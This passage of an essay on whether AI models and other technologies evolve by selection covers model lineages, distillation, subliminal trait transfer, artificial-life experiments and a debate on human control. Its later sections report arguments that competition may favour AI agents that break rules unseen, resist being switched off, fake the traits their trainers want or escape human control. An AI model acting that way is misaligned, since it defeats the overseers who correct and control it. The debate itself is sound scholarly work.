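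Barnet argues that selection acting on borrowed traits is not Darwinian natural selection. This seems wrong, since bacteria borrow genes and still evolve by natural selection. How a variant got its trait is a separate question from whether the trait helped it multiply. Eldredge stressed the tangles for a different reason, to show creationists that the history of designed objects looks quite unlike the history of life.

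Processors have received less of this kind of attention. In *iLORE*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech on the lineage of microprocessors, Furman (2021) noted that data on components and their performance is scattered across many collections, in forms that are hard to analyse, and proposed bringing it together. Such a database can show how chips changed over the years, but showing descent also requires knowing what each design took from which earlier one. Outsiders can see a chip's instruction set, the list of commands it can carry out, but its maker usually keeps the detailed circuit plans secret.

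### Family trees of AI models

Records are much better for AI models that developers share openly, because many developers state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One typical family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members. The base model has 18 children. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are quantized versions, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

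Reproduction is therefore very uneven. Selection requires this, but fame or luck could also cause it. To test for inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the short descriptions the site stores for each model, such as its licence, language and task. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

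If mutation were random, siblings would resemble each other less than they resemble their parent. If each child keeps each of its parent's traits with probability 0.85, independently of its siblings, it shares about 85% of its traits with its parent, but two siblings both keep a given trait only about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). Siblings would agree slightly more often than that, because they might happen to make the same change. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, they must be changing in the same direction. For example, if every child of a model switched to the same new licence, the siblings would all have the same licence but differ from the parent.

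Laufer and colleagues found several drifts of this kind:

- In 320,065 pairs of parent and child, the licence differed 15% of the time, usually because the child had a more permissive one. In some cases this may have broken the terms of the parent's licence.
- The task differed in 23% of pairs. A single ordering, from basic jobs such as filling in a missing word towards classification and reinforcement learning (training by reward), accounted for 95% of these changes.
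- Children listed fewer languages than their parents did, and English became more common.
- The documentation was about half as long, and for about 30% of derived models it contained wording that indicated software had written it.

The researchers take the drifts as a sign of "environmental pressures", such as demand for products in English. Those pressures may be why developers made the changes, but that isn't selection in the sense used here. The figures all compare a child with its parent, and such differences belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. If each model had one child and every child switched to a permissive licence, the drift would be as strong as possible without any selection. It would be evidence of selection if models with permissive licences had more children than similar models without them.

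Popular fine-tuning tools fill in some of a model's description automatically, so part of the resemblance between siblings may come from their developers using the same tool. The study shows descent, which the developers recorded, and change in consistent directions, but it did not examine parameters, so it provides little evidence of how similar the models are internally.

For companies that don't disclose a model's parent, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, developed a way to estimate family relationships from what models write. They took 128 short openings of texts about mathematics or computer code, had each model continue each one 32 times, and compared the first few characters of the results. In their analogy, the openings are genes and the continuations are alleles, the different forms a gene can take. If *P₁(a)* is the proportion of the time that the first model continues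 an opening with *a*, and *P₂(a)* is the same for the second, then

similarity = Σ *P₁(a)P₂(a)* / √(Σ *P₁(a)*² × Σ *P₂(a)*²),

where the sums run over all the continuations of all the openings. It is 1 if the two models have identical habits and 0 if they never give the same continuation. Suppose there is only one opening, which one model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the other does so 60% and 40% of the time. The similarity is then 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or about 0.94. A standard program from genetics turns a table of such figures into a tree.

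Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of a model from the French company Mistral. The true family tree was known, and the tree built from mathematical openings matched it exactly. With openings from computer code, the program got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, most grouped with their own families, but some unrelated ones also ended up close together. These included OPT from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, whose developers had trained them on versions of the same huge collection of web pages. Similar output is therefore good evidence of descent only if the similarity has no other likely source.

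Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks. They left out one family at a time, fitted a formula to the rest, and predicted the missing family's scores. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, so the formula accounted for roughly half of the variation. The correlation was nearly as high within single families. Models that write alike therefore tend to have similar abilities, as we would expect if ability is heritable. Heredity is one of Lewontin's conditions, and users care about benchmark scores, so this is useful evidence that AI models *could* evolve by selection. It doesn't show whether the higher-scoring models had more descendants.

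### Traits that pass between AI models

Some of the similarity may come from *distillation*, in which developers train one model on text generated by another. When the two models belong to different families, this is horizontal transfer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. These models inherited their parameters from Qwen and Llama, but much of their way of solving problems from R1. A family tree based on parameters would omit R1.

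Developers can also *merge* finished models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them. This usually works only if the models have the same base, because otherwise parameters with different functions would be averaged together. Similarly, bacteria splice foreign DNA into their chromosomes most easily where it closely matches their own. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent and likened them to sexual reproduction. However, a merged model can have more than two parents, and the developer decides how much to take from each. If merging became common, almost all the families on Hugging Face might join into one network, making it hard to distinguish separate lineages.

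Horizontal transfer can raise the average quickly without any selection among families. In the earlier example of three families, selection alone would have taken years to bring the average score from 47 close to 60, the score of the best family. If the two weaker families had instead used distillation to learn everything the strongest could do, the average would have reached 60 at once, with no change in any family's share of users. All 13 points would count as transmission. Neither such copying nor selection without new designs could have raised the average above 60.

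Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to copy. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and it sometimes chose cats when asked for its favourite animal. They found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers have since found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The effect generally appeared only if teacher and student had started from the same base model. This is probably because the numbers carry faint traces of how the teacher's parameters have changed, and a student learning to imitate them will shift its own parameters in a similar way only if they were nearly the same as the teacher's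 to begin with.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces the computing power needed by leaving a model's original parameters fixed and training a much smaller set of added ones. If that is right, whether a student model inherits a hidden trait depends on how the developer trains it as well as on common descent. The paper concentrates on models with published parameters because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. That makes it harder to tell whether the same explanation covers the GPT models, in which the effect was most reliable.

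The experiments show that a trait can be inherited without being selected for, since nobody choosing the lists of numbers could have seen a liking for cats in them. Animal breeders have had the same trouble with Dalmatians, which are unusually prone to deafness. The breeders were choosing only the white coat, but the genes that produce it can also damage the inner ear.

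## Directed and undirected evolution

The Dalmatian breeders decided which dogs had puppies, and they knew which coat they wanted, but they had no way of making a useful mutation appear. So they directed some parts of the process and not others. People who disagree about whether human direction stops machines from evolving often have different parts in mind. "Directed" can mean at least three things:

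- *Directed variation*: someone makes a new variant because they expect it to be better. An engineer does this by adding fast memory to a chip because slow memory was holding it back.
- *Directed selection*: someone keeps or drops variants according to a goal, like the pigeon fancier who breeds only from the birds with the largest tails.
- *Control of reproduction*: someone has the power to decide whether a variant reproduces at all. A zookeeper who puts any one male and any one female into each enclosure has this power but isn't selecting for anything.

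In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed to teach a computer by changing a simple program and letting a human experimenter judge the results. He hoped this would be quicker than evolution for two reasons. The experimenter could recognise a good change sooner than survival would reveal it, which is directed selection. The experimenter could also work out the cause of a weakness and think of a change to correct it, which is directed variation. Taylor, Dorin and Korb recount in *Digital Genesis* that Turing taught one such program a few things but did not consider the experiment a real success.

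None of the three requires anyone to foresee the final result. Darwin remarked that whoever first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail never dreamed what its descendants would become. Intel's engineers designed their 1971 chip for a desk calculator. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, distinguishes foresight, the ordinary ability to predict from experience, from clairvoyance, certain knowledge of the future. An engineer can be right about the next version of a chip without knowing what the tenth will be used for.

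### What "undirected" means in biology

Biologists call mutation undirected because a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to happen. The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. When a virus attacks a culture of the bacterium *E. coli*, a few cells survive and pass on their resistance. Luria and Delbrück wanted to distinguish between two explanations, which Greenspan and Kukan (2024) describe in *Historical Highlight*. Either contact with the virus made a few cells resistant, or a few had mutated before the virus arrived and it only killed the rest.

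They could not watch a mutation happen, but the two explanations predict different numbers. Suppose we grow many small cultures separately and then add the virus to all of them. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant, so cultures of equal size should have similar numbers of survivors. The variance should roughly equal the average, as it does for counts of other rare, independent events. With an average of 10 survivors, most cultures would have about 4 to 16.

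If the mutations come first, the number of resistant cells depends on when they occur. In a culture that goes through ten doublings, a cell that mutates with nine still to come leaves 512 resistant descendants, while one that mutates with two to come leaves only 4. Most cultures should then have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional "jackpot" culture should have many.

Luria and Delbrück most often found no resistant cells in the small cultures, but one or a few cultures had hundreds. The variance in the number of resistant cells among these cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. As a check, they took ten samples from a single large culture, where the descendants of any early mutant would have mixed with the other cells. They did this three times, and the variances were only 15, 27 and 3.8. The difference showed that the bacteria had become resistant before they were exposed to the virus.

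The experiment covered one strain and one virus, and Luria and Delbrück wrote that it remained to be seen whether the result was general. One exception is CRISPR-Cas, a defence found in about half of bacteria. It can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA in the cell's own DNA, so that the cell's descendants recognise the virus. The virus itself causes this heritable change, which usually helps the cell. The 1943 strain happened to have no working version of CRISPR-Cas.

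Mutations can be undirected without being equally likely. Some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how Deepa Agashe and colleagues altered the copying machinery of *E. coli* so that it made different kinds of mistakes. Strains that made normally rare mistakes had more helpful mutations available, while strains that made even more of the usual mistakes had up to ten times fewer. A bias of this kind can speed up adaptation or slow it down, but the mutations are still undirected, because the bias would be the same whatever the bacteria needed.

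Starving *E. coli* cells are harder to classify, because they raise their mutation rate just when a new ability might save them. Mesoudi counts this as a kind of biological foresight. But the extra mutations include both harmful and helpful ones, so the cells mutate more often without making each mutation more likely to help.

In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, Kronfeldner (2009) uses *coupling* to mean the extent to which the factors that determine which variants survive also influence which variants arise. Variation is undirected when there is no coupling, but if coupling is total, every new variant is an improvement and selection is unnecessary. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who wrote half a century before Darwin, believed that something like total coupling occurs in living things.

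Most engineering is somewhere in between. Suppose that one in a thousand random changes to a program improves it. Someone who tests random changes will need about a thousand attempts for every improvement. A skilled programmer whose changes help one time in three will need about three. Both have to test their changes and throw out the failures, so both rely on selection, but it accounts for much less of the skilled programmer's progress.

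### Eight cases

Three of the cases in the table need explanation. Darwin used the term *unconscious selection* for what happens when people breed from their best animals without meaning to change the breed. After a century of owners breeding from their best pointers, for example, the breed is very different. In the laboratory evolution of enzymes, biochemists copy a gene using a method that introduces random errors, make the enzyme from each copy, and keep the copies whose enzymes do a chosen job best. A *genetic algorithm* does much the same with candidate solutions to a problem, such as possible shapes for an antenna. It alters and recombines them at random, scores them, and makes more copies of those with high scores.

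| Case | Directed variation | Directed selection | Control of reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild species | No | No | No |
| Pigeon breeding | No, apart from choosing which birds to cross | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious selection | No | Partly: owners want good animals, not a new breed | Yes |
| Laboratory evolution of enzymes | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Genetic algorithms | Usually no | Yes, through the scoring rule | Yes |
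| Gradient descent | Yes | There is a goal, but no rivals to choose between | Nothing reproduces |
| Chip design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Market competition | Yes, within each firm | Buyers have goals, but nobody sets one for the market | Divided among many firms |

Biochemists call their method "directed evolution" because they direct the selection. The mutations are mostly random, which is why the method needs so many attempts. The name can wrongly suggest that engineers design a better enzyme.

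*Gradient descent*, the usual method of training a neural network, is nearly the reverse. If *w* is the list of a model's parameters and *L*(*w*) is its error, each step replaces *w* with

*w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where the gradient ∇*L* records how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The error that measures the model's success also determines the next change, so the coupling is very strong. Compare this with a small step of the same length in a random direction. In a model with *n* parameters, the random step changes the error by only about 0.8/√*n* times as much on average, and half the time it makes the error larger. For a million parameters, that is about 1/1,250 of the effect. But the gradient describes only the slope at the current point, so even here nothing foresees the finished model.

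Markets are the hardest to classify. Buyers choose phones to suit themselves, without planning how phones will develop, much as a peahen chooses a mate without any plan for the future of peacocks. Firms can also change the standard by which buyers or governments judge them. Madsen Pirie of the Adam Smith Institute points out that a failing firm can lobby for subsidies, whereas a mutation cannot lobby its environment. This contrast is slightly overstated, because some animals also change the conditions they have to survive in, as beavers do by building dams.

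### Whether human purpose disqualifies technology

A common argument against cultural evolution is that evolution is blind and culture is not. The psychologist Nick Chater, whom Mesoudi quotes, wrote that culture is the work of "sighted watchmakers". If this argument rules out directed selection, it also rules out evolution in domestic pigeons, because breeders choose which birds reproduce. If it rules out only directed variation, it assumes that evolution requires undirected variation, which is not one of Lewontin's conditions. Kronfeldner thinks that undirected variation is a well-supported fact about living things, but not a requirement for every Darwinian process.

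The economist Richard Nelson made a more careful objection in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism* (2005). He accepts that technology evolves in a broad sense but denies that it does so in close parallel with biology, because human understanding plays a large part both in producing variants and in choosing between them. A team designing an aircraft considers many plans, rejects most of them by calculation and argument, and tests the rest in simulations, in a wind tunnel and as prototypes. Most of the selection happens before an airline can buy the aircraft, among ideas that never become machines. Later selection also differs from biology, because a firm that is losing to its competitors can copy their methods and stay in business, while an animal cannot exchange its genes for better ones.

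The best-known argument that new ideas arise blindly comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as *blind variation and selective retention*. He argued that real advances in knowledge go "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience" and are "in this sense blind", though he did not mean that people guess at random. However much a designer knows, nobody can be sure beforehand that the new part of a design will work, so someone has to try it. Nelson concedes that new departures in science and technology are partly blind in Campbell's sense.

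Kronfeldner replies that this saves the comparison with biology by making it trivial, since nobody thinks inventors are infallible. The example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Kekulé could not be certain, but his knowledge of chemistry both suggested the ring and helped him judge it. This influence of the same knowledge on both steps is coupling, which Luria and Delbrück had shown to be absent in their bacteria.

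Campbell also answered that the knowledge guiding a guess is itself the product of earlier trial and error. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about design in general. He contrasted "skyhooks", which would lift things by a miracle, with "cranes", which do real lifting but originally arose through undirected evolution. The human brain is a crane, so an engineer's purposes are also a product of evolution.

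This is a good reply to anyone who thinks purpose must have come from outside nature. But it doesn't remove the difference between an engineer and a mutation, because a crane lifts things faster than anyone could without one. Kronfeldner adds that a giraffe's environment does not work like a chemist's knowledge. The tree a giraffe feeds on did not come from earlier selection among giraffes, and it does not steer mutations toward longer necks.

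Some evidence on how much designers can foresee comes from Mesoudi, who collects cases in which inventors were lucky or wrong. Teflon, X-rays and penicillin were accidental discoveries. Thomas Edison intended the phonograph of 1877 mainly for office dictation and actively opposed its use for music. These cases show that inventors can misjudge what people will want, but not how often they do, since nobody drew the cases at random. Edison misjudged buyers, but his machine did record and play back sound as he had designed it to, so the variation was directed successfully.

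The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson defend cultural evolution without claiming that variation is blind. They use the term *guided variation* for when people learn a technique, improve it through their own trials, and pass on the improved version. They distinguish this from *payoff-biased* copying, in which people imitate whoever is most successful. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, gives the example of someone whose uncle's bow shoots farther. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and has its sinew attached with a different plait. The nephew copies all three features, although only the plait matters. If enough people copy in this way, the useful plait spreads without anyone knowing why it works.

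They also explain how such tinkering can improve a complicated tool. Half of all very small random changes to a decent bow will make it better, unless it is already the best of its kind, whereas large random changes almost never will. Small gains add up over generations. North American blacksmiths took about a century to develop the heavier, flat-backed felling axe from the light-backed axe that European traders brought. European shipbuilders took more than five hundred years to develop the modern rudder and the hull changes that made it work well.

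The best answer on Nelson's side is that although a bowyer can copy a bow without understanding it, nobody could lay out the billions of transistors in a modern chip by imitation. Boyd and colleagues themselves list as an unsolved problem whether people usually have to pass on an understanding of causes for technology to improve. Their evidence is strongest for tools whose makers had no theory of how the tools worked, while Nelson's is strongest for industries with laboratories and simulators.

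More recent work takes intermediate positions. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both the view that directed variation refutes cultural evolution and the view that all cultural variation is blind. In *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, Mesoudi (2020) distinguishes cultural change in which some variants spread at the expense of others from change in which people consistently alter what they learn in one direction. These correspond roughly to the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation, so the dispute is largely about the size of each term. Lewens argues that cultural selection is not needed to explain why a practice becomes well suited to its purpose.

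The third step of the claim that machines evolve, that human direction does not stop the process from being evolution, is therefore true of directed selection. It is also true of control of reproduction, on which Scaruffi's denial mostly depends, since Butler's flowers evolve even though they need bees. (Who will control the copying of AI models in future is a separate dispute.)

For directed variation, the step is true only as long as designers make mistakes that someone has to weed out. They still make plenty. But the better their guesses are, the less we can learn from the history of life about how fast their machines will improve, because life depended on mostly undirected mutations. The same is true if the designer is an AI system.

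### Programs that evolved with little direction

If evolution in computers produced steady progress without human direction, the comparison with life would be a much better guide to the future of machines. Several researchers have tested whether it does. In Barricelli's 1953 experiments, the numbers soon stopped changing. Taylor and colleagues explain that in later versions with a board game, two groups of numbers competing for the same space played each other, and the winner could reproduce. This introduced some directed selection, because the groups now had to be good at a game that Barricelli had chosen.

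In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described *Tierra*, a simulated computer in which programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, an "ancestor" of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Random errors altered the copies, and a routine called the reaper deleted old or faulty programs when memory filled up. Soon there were programs of only 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts then became resistant to these parasites, and other programs exploited the parasites. Ray had set no goal, so neither the variation nor the selection was directed, but both the ancestor and the language in which its descendants mutated were deliberately designed.

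*Avida*, a later system, also starts with a handwritten ancestor, but it gives extra processing time to programs that carry out logical operations. In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded nine operations, the hardest of which was to compare two numbers and report where their digits agree. Programs that could do this evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only the hardest operation, none of the 50 populations evolved it. The mutations were random in both experiments, but in the first, people had chosen a series of easier tasks that led towards the hardest.

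In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without an ancestor program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each 64 random characters long. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions, such as moving a pointer or copying a character. In each round, the software joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program and cut it in half again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers neither scored the programs nor designed them to reproduce.

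Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs. Only 3 of 1,000 short runs of 128 rounds ended in a takeover, so self-copying programs were rarely there from the start. About half of the long runs still ended in a takeover when random mutation was switched off and the pairings followed a fixed pattern. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified one another.

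Members of the same Google team have since revised that conclusion. In 2024 they could recognise a self-copying program only after its descendants had filled the soup. For Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, they built a detector that finds the first one, and compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first one that copies itself |
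|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| All characters equally likely | 29 million |
| Characters as frequent as those the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Half of the characters are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the character 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

So interaction was not an especially good way to find a program that copies itself, although such a program needed it to spread. A fairer comparison changes only a few characters at a time, as the soup does. With one character in a hundred changing at each step, the search took 440 million programs when all characters were equally frequent. With the best set of frequencies it took about 990,000, which still beat the soup.

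The bottom row of the table also shows how much a little human knowledge speeds up the search. The researchers knew that copying needs instructions, and that a pointer starting 64 places along would be at the beginning of the partner program. When they built these two facts into the random generator, they found a self-copying program about 300 times sooner than when they treated all characters alike. Each program was still random, but people had chosen the odds with the result in mind, so the variation was partly directed.

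The choice of language mattered even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 characters long. No self-copying program appeared by itself, even after billions of runs. When they planted one, its copies often took over quickly. They then made a variant of the language in which a self-copying program needed only 25 characters, but still none appeared.

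### Why such systems stop producing novelty

Taylor and colleagues write that these experiments usually produce a burst of interesting activity, then settle into a nearly stable state in which nothing qualitatively new happens. More recent papers report the same. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity. Researchers call the missing property *open-endedness*, the ability to keep producing new kinds of things indefinitely. They disagree on how to measure it, so it is hard to say exactly when a system has stopped producing anything new.

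The programs probably reach a standstill because very few variants do anything useful in so simple a world, not because they run out of variants. There are 256⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible programs of 64 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In Tierra, a program succeeds by copying itself quickly, and a shorter program takes less time to copy. Once a program copies itself well, almost any addition slows it down. Parasites delay the standstill, because hosts then gain by resisting them, but there are only so many ways to steal or protect a copying routine.

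Another reason, suggested by Avida, is that a useful ability may need many changes together. If none of them helps by itself, random mutation is very unlikely to produce them all. Selection can then leave a population with a design that no small change would improve, even though much better designs exist. In nature, a part that evolved for one purpose can sometimes serve another. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. A simulated world with only one or two ways to survive offers few such opportunities.

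The rules of these worlds also stay the same. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses a distinction by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues between variation, which stays within a model of a system; innovation, which changes the model; and transformation, which changes the concepts used to build it. Only innovation and transformation count towards open-endedness. Tierra's parasites were arguably an innovation, since a description of the ancestor would not cover them. But no program in Tierra could add an instruction to the language or a new resource to the memory. Living things do change what is available to others. When early microbes began releasing oxygen, they made a new way of life possible.

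The experiments may also have been too small and too short. A gram of soil can hold a billion bacteria, several thousand times the population of the Google soup, and life has had billions of years to evolve. Nobody has shown that a much larger Tierra would stop too. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless think that inheritance, variation and differences in reproduction are not enough, and that simulated worlds must treat energy, matter and the physical environment more realistically. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes a food chain in which some programs live on the output of others, so that the conditions for success keep changing. Such a food chain might keep producing novelty, but this has not yet been demonstrated.

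Other recent attempts get more novelty by reintroducing some direction. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, generates a target for a simulated world, starting from a prompt such as "an extraterrestrial life". An optimiser adjusts the simulation to match the target, and the model then generates another. The patterns differ widely from one target to the next, but the novelty comes largely from a model trained on human pictures and writing.

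*TerraLingua* (2026) criticises using prompts to push models towards novelty, and instead lets agents built on language models develop in a shared world without objectives set by the experimenters. But the agents still start with a great deal of human knowledge, so anything new they do is weak evidence about what undirected variation could achieve.

People have given commercial hardware both new parts and new purposes. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games, which apply the same simple arithmetic to millions of points at once. Around 2010, researchers found that these chips were also very good at training neural networks, and the makers then redesigned them for that work. Tierra's programs, by contrast, had to keep copying themselves in the same block of memory.

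## Whether humans will keep directing the selection of AI

For now, people decide which AI models get copied. A company trains a model, tests it, and either releases it or deletes it. In the terms Boudry and Friederich borrow from animal breeding, such models are *domesticated* because humans control their reproduction. A *feral* AI would spread without anyone's permission. House cats are somewhere in between, since they live with people but mostly choose their own mates.

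In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will gradually weaken human control over which AI systems are selected, and that natural selection will then favour systems that spread at our expense. If he is right, humans may also stop deciding how fast AI develops.

### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
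2. Competition between companies and between states weakens deliberate human choice over which AI systems spread.
3. Selection then favours selfish systems.

Hendrycks expects many different AI agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones even if developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. More accurate or efficient agents will also attract more users. Few people dispute this part of the argument, but pigeons kept by a breeder also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so these conditions don't show whether humans will keep directing the selection of AI.

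The premise about competition rests on a story in which companies gradually delegate more to AI agents. At first, a company has people check everything its agent does. After months without a correction, the checks look like a waste of money, and the company drops them. It then gives the agent vaguer goals, such as planning a marketing campaign based on what worked before, and may give it a bank account and authority over other agents. Companies that refuse to delegate this much lose business to competitors that do.

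Hendrycks sees the start of this in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Neural networks can do far more, but even their developers don't fully understand how. This is a fair example of engineers giving up an understanding they valued in return for performance. But they knew they were giving it up, so it is weaker evidence that they were losing control over selection.

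"Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A lion that cared for every cub would have fewer of its own. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. An agent will also tend to last longer if switching it off would disrupt the company's work.

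Animals often help one another, but mainly when the other is a relative or can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason would protect people from far more capable AI systems, because such systems would not be related to people and would have little to gain from them.

The example of the two agents leaves out customers and courts. Extra options are an advantage only if using them is profitable, and a company whose agent commits fraud may lose more than it gained. Whether selection favours selfish systems therefore depends on who is selecting and how much of the systems' behaviour they can observe.

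### Breeding for obedience

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he uses a definition broad enough to include dog breeding to show that AI will evolve, then relies on what happens in wild species to show that it will become selfish. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. He can reasonably ignore the difference when asking whether a population will evolve, but it matters for predicting what the population will turn into.

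In many dog breeds, people killed or refused to breed the animals that attacked them, so aggression lowered a dog's fitness. Breeders of fighting dogs selected for aggression instead, and an army might likewise breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" means only that the breeders' wishes decide the result, not that the result is safe.

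Competition can make those wishes stronger. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid those that seem dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected rival operators to cut corners.

But an air crash is sudden and public, and passengers want to avoid it. Someone using electricity can't tell which reactor it came from, so regulators probably did more for nuclear safety than customers did. An AI system can do harm slowly and privately, and its user may enjoy what causes the harm, such as constant agreement. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has many more uses than a reactor, so the ways it might fail are harder to list in advance, and its developers understand it less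 well. To the second point, Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though they sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

A more pessimistic view appears in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It compares people who train AI to natural selection rather than to engineers, because they push a system until it behaves as they want without knowing what inside it produces the behaviour. It also describes the systems as stumbling around blindly. That description is wrong about gradient descent, in which the error determines the next change, but the text is right that trainers select by behaviour.

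That would be a serious problem if an AI system could work out which traits its breeders wanted and fake them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish before it had any reason to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This counts against Hendrycks's argument, which requires selection to produce the selfishness. It doesn't rule out AI systems acquiring selfish goals in some other way, such as by imitating the people whose writing they learn from, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does.

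They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the systems would probably evolve a drive to survive and dominate, and would resist anyone who tried to switch them off. But AI systems that escaped human control might also plan their own successors. Selection would then be directed again, though by AI systems instead of humans.

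### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines *evolvable AI* as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, humans decide what counts as fit and control reproduction, as they do with genetic algorithms. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting a standard, as it did among Tierra's programs.

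These resemble Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI. As the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks reports on the news site Stuff, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that catastrophe is less likely if humans keep a breeder's control. They disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how secure that control is.

They think some current methods are already moving towards an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the software stores promising versions as parents for later ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which versions have offspring, and that no version has reproduced in the wild. The process is still breeding, although people have automated most of it.

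Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers bred cows for milk and corn for larger cobs, which made neither harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and people's greater intelligence lets them control other species. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for better play for decades, and the best now beat every human grandmaster but are no harder to control.

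Chess programs show that a system can be skilled without wanting to dominate, but they can only choose moves. An agent that can run commands, spend money and write software needs some of the same abilities for ordinary work that it would need to escape. Developers who select for the work will get those abilities too, whether or not the agent wants to use them that way.

Open models raise a different problem. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and change it. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social platform may then select for holding users' attention, and a criminal for getting past security filters. Boudry sees these people as many breeders, like the thousands of farmers and dog owners who produced today's breeds without a central plan. He thinks they are less likely to produce a single selfish type because they want different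 things.

Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, but people can direct selection at every step without anyone controlling the whole population. Each person who copies the model decides to do so, but nobody, including its developer, can any longer stop all the others. A medieval farmer could likewise decide which of his own dogs had puppies, but he couldn't have stopped all dogs from breeding.

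### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry made the same case more briefly in a comment in PNAS, calling the paper's estimate of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their paper in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), arguing that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also argued that breeding can go wrong, because people can test a complex AI system only by watching what it does, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure.

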